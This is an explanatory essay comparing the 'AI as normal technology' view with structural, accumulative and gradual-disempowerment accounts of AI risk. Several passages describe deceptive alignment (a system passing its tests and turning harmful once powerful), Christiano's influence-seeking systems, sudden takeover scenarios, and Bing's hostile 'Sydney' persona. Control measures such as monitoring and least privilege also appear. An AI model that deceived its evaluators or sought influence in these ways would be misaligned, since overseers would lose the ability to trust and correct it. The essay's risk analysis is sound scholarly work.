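# AI as normal technology and structural AI risk: shared concerns and remaining disagreements

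## Two schools that locate AI's dangers in institutions

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence, like electricity or the internet, transforms societies but spreads slowly, and that people and institutions shape it as it spreads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Structural risk is an older idea, from research on how governments and companies should handle AI. It refers to danger that arises from incentives, competition and the distribution of power around AI rather than from a single accident or malicious act.

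People in both schools look for AI's dangers mainly in markets, states, workplaces and the press, rather than in the better-known scenario where a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) quickly takes control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious but survivable harms. Several structural-risk theorists, however, think much the same harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its own future.

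### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the social process by which a technology becomes widely used, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so fast progress in methods does not necessarily bring fast change in society.

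Their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The hospital software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions partly relied on doctors having already spotted the condition. Errors like this make hospitals, courts and insurers cautious. Safety also slows learning through trial and error. AlphaZero taught itself chess in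 a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement for more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash freely.

The essay's adoption figures are too old to show much about late 2026. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The thesis doesn't depend on AI staying weak, though. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. This makes the thesis harder to test. Rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences would count against it, and they say people should keep tracking such adoption.

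In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor name one other weak point, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They doubt that this would produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the software, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. By November 2026 the school was treating the prospect as something to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take it seriously but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

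### Power, not intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They argue that different species can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters for society is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human brains and bodies have hardly changed since prehistory, but tools and knowledge have advanced so much that a civilisation able to alter the planet's climate would look superintelligent to its ancestors. They see AI as one more tool that adds to human power.

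People fear that AI systems will become more capable, use their capabilities to acquire power, and then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from acquiring power, so they work on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from acquiring power, using ordinary engineering: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit, and the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its job requires. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction between capability and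 power to reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which control becomes infeasible.

All of this depends on organisations withholding power from AI. A firm whose rivals let AI run purchasing or hiring unsupervised may feel it has to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill in where the market falls short. That may be right for many industries, but it is a claim about incentives, which are the central concern of structural-risk theorists.

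The argument about power rests on a rejection of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties determine its effects on society. In the *guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*. They write that his technical predictions were eerily accurate but that his social predictions mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that nearly everyone was surprised by the spread of AI companions and by the delusions some users developed while talking to chatbots.

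One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but the general point seems sound. It may also be unwelcome to the normal-technology school, because if social effects are this hard to foresee, nobody can be very confident that the bad ones will stay limited. The school's answer is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from whatever harm occurs.

### Why they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative"

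Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, even though no one meant any harm and the system worked as designed. This happens because the instructions or the design failed to capture what people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, using "speculative" in a precise sense.

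The term "speculative risk" rests on a contrast between two kinds of probability. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, so the 2% measured the astronomers' ignorance, which further observations removed. A 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the events that will decide the matter haven't happened yet and can't be observed. A speculative risk is like the asteroid in that the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. Calling a risk speculative therefore doesn't mean that it is improbable or that people can stop investigating it.

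In the classic story of misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the true risk might be zero, because organisations don't hand consequential decisions to a system before it has done well at smaller ones. If a robot stole from the shop because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible", the owner would send it for repair the same day.

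A harder version of the worry is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. AI can help to detect it, developers can examine a model's internals, and many of the defences (protected infrastructure, financial controls, safety regulation) are outside the AI system. They still agree that alignment remains unsolved, as they write in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint article with the *AI 2027* team.

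The argument from gradual trust is convincing for a machine that takes orders too literally, but much weaker for one that passes its tests in order to gain influence. Safety then depends more on outside defences, which are largely institutions such as regulators, auditors, security teams and courts. The case for calm about misalignment therefore depends on the health of institutions that AI might itself be damaging, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the ways it might do so.

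### The systemic risks

"Systemic risk" is Narayanan and Kapoor's term for large social harms that they rank below catastrophe. Their list runs as follows:

- entrenched bias and discrimination
- massive job losses in particular occupations
- worse working conditions
- rising inequality
- concentration of power
- erosion of social trust
- pollution of the information people rely on
- decline of the free press
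- democratic backsliding
- mass surveillance
- support for authoritarian government

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that, if its thesis is right, these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones, because they need no exotic assumptions. People and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests, as they have used every other powerful tool, and AI will amplify instabilities that societies already have. The paper's precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and led to responses that included socialism and Marxism.

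The ranking depends on that "if", and it isn't calculated. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put probabilities on AI catastrophe because, they argue, there is neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to reason from. They rely instead on history, which is a reasonable guide to harms that have happened before but a poor one to a harm that could happen only once.

They also make one exception. In discussing accidents, they consider a company so large that its carelessness with AI might destroy civilisation along with the company, and they comment that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident. In this case, a risk they list as systemic is the root cause of a catastrophe. They pursue this idea only in their policy advice, which favours resilience and decentralisation over nonproliferation (limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI).

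### Structural risk

Six years earlier, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out the structural view in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (such as a fraudster using a faked video), and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They added a third perspective, structure, to cover how technology shapes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment shapes the technology.

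Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example of a harm with neither a culprit nor a malfunction. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war. The timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and governments acting largely in self-defence, unsure what their neighbours intended, had to decide in a hurry. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example only has to be possible to show that the categories of accident and misuse leave something out.

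AI could have an effect like that of the railways in a nuclear crisis. Deterrence works while each side believes that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a government might doubt that it could strike back, and might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present this scenario as an illustration and say that its plausibility remains to be seen.

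Institutional pressures can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better engineer under the same pressure might have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause is whether the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

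Later writers have clarified the idea and broadened it. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) builds on the same work, and Clarke's framing distinguishes AI risks that have structural causes (such as the Uber crash) from other risks that AI helps to cause (such as nuclear war). Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) adds feedback loops between the two, and compares AI with fossil fuels, whose effects spread indirectly from coal-fired railways to polluted cities, mechanised armies and a warmer atmosphere. Kilian also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That is probably true, but it makes the concept less useful, because a category that includes most of them doesn't help much in choosing what to work on. It is more useful to ask how much of a given risk would remain if everyone involved were competent and well-meaning.

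Structural risk, so defined, is a claim about what causes a harm and leaves its severity open. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopoly, displaced workers, lost privacy and nuclear war, and the first three would fit on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Differences in vocabulary hide much of the disagreement between the schools. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic" for effects that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems, which is close to "structural" and also leaves severity open. The normal-technology essay defines systemic risks as less than catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert judgement), treats cause and severity separately. It lists competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power as risks in their own right, and its 272 experts judged how severe the harm from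 each risk might be, up to and including catastrophe.

### Slow failure and sudden takeover

The idea that such processes could end in permanent loss took shape at about the same time. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a gradual failure rather than the stock image of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A police force can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and a company can raise profits by manipulating its customers instead of serving them. Christiano argues that because machine learning is very good at hitting measurable targets, it strengthens institutions' existing bias toward them, and human reasoning gradually loses its power to correct the course. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper",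 people may well keep getting richer, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave helpfully only while that serves them, until a war or some other shock sets off breakdowns from which people cannot recover. Christiano presents both halves as what happens if people fail to align AI with their intentions. The essay is therefore more a precursor to the structural school than part of it, because the school's later writers think civilisation could fail even if individual AI systems did as they were told.

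Two later works focus on the slow route to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, where one overwhelming event causes catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where many smaller harms build up to it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Their subtitle includes the phrase "systemic existential risks", which makes no sense as Narayanan and Kapoor use those terms.

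The sudden-takeover position has the longest history of the three. Its best-known recent statement, *AI 2027*, forecasts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. The threshold it watches for is strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who stand close to the normal-technology school, trace this thinking to the science fiction of the 1990s and find it scandalous that it still shapes debate. That origin doesn't determine whether the forecast is right.

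| Position | Source of danger | Speed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | People and organisations that use AI for their own ends and so amplify existing instabilities | Decades, at the pace of diffusion | Severe social harm, such as entrenched inequality or democratic backsliding, probably short of existential catastrophe |
| Structural risk | Incentives, competition and the distribution of power around AI | Mostly gradual, though a shock may bring on the final collapse | Existential catastrophe, including permanent human disempowerment |
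| Sudden takeover | A misaligned superintelligence that gains power over humanity | Abrupt, typically soon after AI automates AI research | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |

The structural row describes the writers who take the idea furthest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made no claim about existential catastrophe, and a reader could accept their whole essay and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on the last column.

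The top two rows describe the source of danger differently more in wording than in substance. Both describe companies and governments pursuing their interests with a powerful new tool, under rules written for an older one. Both schools fear damaged institutions, and the most likely crux between them, a disagreement whose resolution would change at least one side's conclusion, is whether those institutions can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents, from the factory dynamo to the Industrial Revolution, describe painful adjustment by societies that still needed their workers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need made the adjustment possible. They argue that institutions have an implicit alignment with people, a tendency to serve them because they depend on their work and cooperation, and that AI could end that dependence.

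## Accumulative risk: serious damage or permanent catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to structural-risk theory in one paragraph of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. After listing the systemic risks, they write that the shift of focus they recommend "roughly maps onto" Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. But they write that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, while their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also differ from Kasirzadeh in thinking that such risks, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

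The remark about attackers is partly right, but it resolves little of the disagreement, which is mostly about whether the damage could be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor address that question in only one sentence.

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. The paperclip story is the standard example, and the philosopher Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up over a long time and wear down society's resilience, until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

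Kasirzadeh lists six familiar kinds of social risk: unaccountable AI systems and owners, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic and environmental instability. Researchers usually treat these as ethical issues, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake, and compares their build-up to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem. The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a drawn-out "whimper" in his 2002 list of existential risks.

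Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. In this account, many AI systems each cause a local disruption. These disruptions spread only along the links between particular parts of society, whereas the superintelligence of the decisive story can reach everything. Where disruptions from different sources meet, they amplify one another. For instance, deepfakes that make people distrust official announcements would make a banking panic harder to stop. As the damage mounts, society also gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen existing instabilities than to end them. Eventually society crosses a critical threshold, beyond which a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse.

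The hypothesis depends almost entirely on its claim about self-correction. If society kept repairing itself at the usual rate, small harms could continue for a century without adding up to much. The mechanism is plausible, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate that rate, leaves the value of the threshold to other work, and calls for simulations to test how the feedback loops interact.

### The perfect storm

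Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a "perfect storm" scenario called MISTER, after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The original version is set in 2035. People can hardly tell deepfakes from reality, and propagandists tailor messages to each person. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices become able to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including nominal democracies, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and lose trust in the press and the state. Automated trading makes markets more volatile, and investors struggle to tell deceptive financial products from sound ones.

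In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents simultaneously. The blackouts crash already fragile markets, and the crash leads to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that order is hard to restore. Minor errors in AI systems, tolerable in calm conditions, grow into failures in healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that irreversible collapse has become a real possibility.

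The story is a good account of how a society with many manageable weaknesses could fail all at once. But it ends at the collapse and doesn't cover the survivors' next fifty years, which would show whether the collapse was irreversible.

### Does the argument need attackers?

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark is a fair description of the scenario, in which propagandists, criminals and bioterrorists do much of the early damage and an orchestrated attack starts the final collapse. But the hypothesis itself requires only "some stressor event". Kasirzadeh's examples of disruption include a software bug and a trading error, and she uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how fast a local crisis can spread.

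Much of the accumulative risk scenario does not depend on malicious actors. In it, governments expand surveillance in the name of national security, and trading algorithms amplify market swings that nobody intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI catastrophes by features such as intent, classifies gradual or accumulative loss of control as unintentional. It also points out that the process starts with capable, useful AI, which people want, so most of the risk management has to happen later, as AI enters the economy.

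Removing the attackers makes the scenario less likely. Power grids on three continents seldom fail at the same moment by accident, and an attacker can choose to strike when a society is weakest. Without attackers, the failures would probably develop more slowly and coincide less closely, but the mechanism would still work.

The schools are closer on this point than the essay suggests, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor cite the February 2024 preprint. In the preprint's scenario, the economic trouble came from deceptive products and sudden market crashes. Kasirzadeh's January 2025 revision adds concerns about the current path of capitalism, including job losses, a universal basic income that fails because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes, and a world where the richest 0.1% control over 70% of all wealth.

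### An irreversible shift with nobody to blame

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick goes further, arguing that AI could cause an irreversible political change without malign actors or a malfunction. Butterick is not a neutral observer, since he is co-counsel for plaintiffs in several AI lawsuits, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

It starts from the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that some technologies have political effects because they work well. Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, Davis, that only well-funded growers could afford. Nobody designed it to push out growers or workers, but the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

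Butterick expects AI to do something similar to whole democracies. Companies sell AI to employers as a replacement for labour, and people who lose their wages come to depend on what Butterick calls "goodies", cheap or free goods and services that the AI companies provide. These might eventually include food and health care, as in the company towns of the late nineteenth century. The safety net then rests on private contracts instead of public law. The American government can't stop someone's unemployment cheque because they criticised it, but a company could withdraw its benefits for that reason. Citizens would therefore tend to side with the companies against the government, and workers would have lost the leverage that helped earlier labour movements win.

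Butterick cites the "resource curse" of oil-dependent countries as evidence that such an arrangement can sustain itself. A government with oil revenue depends less on taxes and so has less reason to answer to taxpayers, while the people who control the oil can spend the proceeds on keeping control. Venezuela was a stable liberal democracy from 1958 to the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, paid for popular social programmes with oil money while ending term limits and taking control of the judiciary. After oil prices fell in 2014, Nicolás Maduro established a dictatorship. The leaders said they needed more power to sustain prosperity in good years and to restore it in bad ones.

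The comparison has weaknesses. Chávez and Maduro sought power deliberately, so Venezuela is an odd example of a decline without malign actors. Norway found oil in the 1960s and remains a robust liberal democracy, with a sovereign wealth fund worth over $2 trillion. Butterick counts Norway's high dropout and unemployment rates as symptoms of the resource curse, but a democracy can survive those. The contrast between the two countries suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are before the oil money arrives.

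Butterick also uses "extinction" in the title narrowly, to mean the end of democratic possibility in the United States, and compares literal human extinction to a lightning strike. One country permanently losing its democracy wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe. Butterick ends the essay by saying that AI companies still need people more than people need them, so the irreversible part hasn't happened yet.

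Even so, Butterick's argument separates the source of a risk from whether society can recover from it, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as one question. Butterick shares their premise that AI amplifies trends already present in capitalism, but reaches a conclusion they reject. Worrying about capitalism instead of cyberattackers is therefore not, in itself, a reason to expect recovery.

### Severity and permanence

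Severity is how bad the damage is, and permanence is whether people can ever undo it. A war can kill millions and still end in recovery, while a comfortable loss of self-government might last indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two apart by splitting existential risk into separate terms, which in slightly simplified notation are:

$$p_{\text{existential}} = p_{\text{cat}} \times I_{\text{cat}} + p_{\text{other}}$$

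Here $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of a catastrophe, and $I_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that a catastrophe ends in permanent loss. The last term covers permanent loss without a prior catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's blackouts and wars belong in the product, and a global version of Butterick's decline would belong in the last term.

The split also shows that $I_{\text{cat}}$ can rise while total risk falls. This happens if a government mainly prevents catastrophes that people would have recovered from, because the remaining ones are harder to recover from on average. A claim that recovery is getting harder therefore needs to be read together with the other terms.

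How likely damage is to last depends heavily on the rate of repair, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI does equally severe damage to a national court system in two different worlds. In the first, the courts have a 30% chance of repair each decade, so the chance that they are still broken after a century is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. In the second, AI has also cut the chance of repair to 3% a decade, so the chance that they are still broken after a century is 0.97 to the power of ten, or about 74%.

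Even the 74% figure doesn't make the damage permanent, because with a steady 3% chance of repair per decade, repair becomes very likely if one waits long enough. For the damage to have a real chance of lasting for ever, the repair rate must keep falling towards zero. Suppose it starts at 30% per decade but halves every decade, because each decade of damage weakens the people who would repair the courts. The chance that nobody ever repairs the courts is then about 51%.

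| Chance of repair per decade (illustrative) | Still broken after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 30% | 3% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Steady 3% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 30% at first, halving every decade | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The bottom row roughly matches Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which accumulating damage erodes a society's capacity to correct itself. A low but steady rate of recovery could still be disastrous, because it would leave the society vulnerable to another shock for centuries.

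All this concerns one institution in one country. If ten countries suffered the same damage independently, and each had a 74% chance of still being broken after a century, the chance that all ten were still broken would be about 5%. An existential catastrophe therefore also requires the failures to be linked, so that no healthy society is left to help the others or show them an alternative.

### What the evidence says about repair

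Narayanan and Kapoor largely assume that societies can recover. Their only support near the claim is the Industrial Revolution, which shows that technology has caused upheaval on this scale before. They don't explain why societies should recover again as they did then. Their closing remarks give a general reason for using such precedents: AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the established patterns to hold unless specific evidence points the other way. That is a sensible starting point, but it relies heavily on one kind of evidence.

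Narayanan and Kapoor could have made a stronger case with an example already in their essay, the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to this sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers. Kasirzadeh rightly cites flash crashes as a source of instability, and Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite this one as an example of successful regulation.

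Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute what social media's recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Most of the systemic risks on their list, such as the erosion of trust or the decline of the press, resemble the harms of social media more than transport accidents, so their own analysis suggests that repair in those areas will be slow.

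*AI as Normal Technology* does not seem to take recovery entirely for granted, since its case for resilience includes urging policymakers to protect the free press and equitable labour markets. That advice only helps if someone is able and willing to follow it. The paper also describes only its view of the median outcome. It declines to forecast beyond the world of advanced AI it sketches, on the grounds that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. But whether a loss is permanent depends on everything that happens afterwards, so without a longer forecast the paper can fairly call permanent loss unproven but has little basis for calling it unlikely.

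Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse might reach everyone, but not why it would last, since the connections that spread viruses and panics also carry vaccines and emergency loans. The strongest argument for her reply is that a worldwide collapse, unlike the fall of Rome, would leave no outside society to help rebuild.

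She also allows a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which the accumulating harms are catastrophic but not existential. Some later writers take a similar view. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for harms that build up through repeated everyday use of AI, and treats them as a problem that is separate from existential risk but also deserves attention. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this view.

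In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the stronger reading. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe feedback that runs only one way, with harms reinforcing harms while society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, according to Jedlička, people would notice, argue about what was happening and organise, and different political systems would diverge. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does discuss self-correction and argues that it weakens. However, her scenario supports the criticism, because when people finally protest, they only add to the chaos.

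Opposition may not repair anything. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, and thinks the worst disruptions might come from people reacting to the mere expectation of very powerful AI, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

AI could also damage the means by which people ask for repairs. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, place systemic risks between individual harms and existential scenarios, as "severe but not necessarily irreversible". One of their examples is a public consultation in which the agency checks everyone's identity, so fraud is rare. Officials have long treated a polished, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared about the issue. Once most people write with AI, polish shows very little about how much they care, and the agency can misread the public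 even though every letter is legitimate and every model works as intended. They add that weakened institutions are less able to respond to later and greater risks. Their example gives a more specific reason for the repair rate to fall than anything in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it is hypothetical and they don't measure its effect.

To support their confidence, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that repair remains reasonably likely in societies that depend heavily on AI. Past recoveries support this only if their causes persist, including the bargaining power of people whose work others need. Structural-risk theorists have more to prove if they claim that the damage would be permanent. They would have to show that AI would do more than slow repair, and that the chance of repair would keep falling in most of the world at once, faster than opponents could organise to raise it.

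Both sides favour monitoring that could produce some of the evidence. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data on how harms combine, and Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. Researchers could use these records to see how long countries take to restore a damaged court system or press, and whether recovery slows as AI spreads. This would take more than a decade, because a steady 30% chance of repair and one that starts at 30% and halves every decade are the same for the first ten years.

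## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Past recoveries may have depended on the bargaining power of people whose work others needed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, explains how AI could remove that power. The paper assumes that AI gradually becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and that companies, governments and individuals adopt it for ordinary reasons. Unlike *AI 2027*, it doesn't assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to seize control.

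### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned, in this sense, to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought to function at all.
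3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may follow that incentive more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

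Most of this depends on implicit alignment, which comes from institutions' need for people. Unlike voting or striking, it works without anyone asking for anything. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote, even if its leaders care little about the public. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. They also think it is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

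The nearest thing to a society whose institutions don't need people is a state that lives on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues make this comparison, as Butterick does, and Norway poses the same difficulty for both. Institutions' dependence on people has also often done those people little good. Slave economies, for example, depended entirely on the work of slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done abhorrent things while relying on people. They claim only that dependence limits how badly people can be treated, because a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses.

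Pensioners are a harder case for the gradual disempowerment argument. Rich democracies look after millions of people whose work nobody needs any more, which suggests that votes can protect people without economic leverage. But pensioners live among relatives and neighbours who still work, and nobody knows how safe pensions would be if everyone depended on one.

### One mechanism for each system

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic argument with a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going. Customers can afford it because they do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, people would have less to spend,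 and firms would have less reason to make what people want. This could happen without anyone intending it. The process could start early, since firms and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, and the resulting lack of skills makes it more likely that AI will be needed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on evolutionary theory in its account of culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed human minds to do so. A harmful idea can spread for a time, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such an idea going without human believers.

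Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered later models' training data, and even models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney became famous through people who found it fascinating, but it does show that a cultural pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

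The mechanism for the state is the automation of force. Governments rely on police, soldiers and intelligence officers to stay in power, which gives the public some protection. A ruler who mistreats the people from whom the army recruits risks a coup, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop unrest before it put pressure on anyone. This is the most convincing of the mechanisms, because a government would only have to automate one kind of work, and AI wouldn't have to outdo people at nearly everything.

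### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which these systems check one another can carry harmful influence just as well. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that solving a problem in one part of society can worsen a problem in another. If a government protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made media by deciding what AI systems may publish, it gains great power over how citizens understand the world, including how they see the government. If citizens instead get more direct control over the state, AI's effects on public opinion have more influence over the state. Redistributing AI's profits has a similar drawback, since people who live on state payments depend on the state's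 goodwill.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a good objection: the economy, culture and the state start out in reasonable shape, so their influence on one another might keep them that way. A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that the feedback could easily go in the other direction, especially if the idea that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible becomes popular. That is possible, but neither Davidson nor the co-author can tell which direction is more likely. The paper's best reason for pessimism is that the same incentive, to replace people with something cheaper and faster, acts on all three systems at once.

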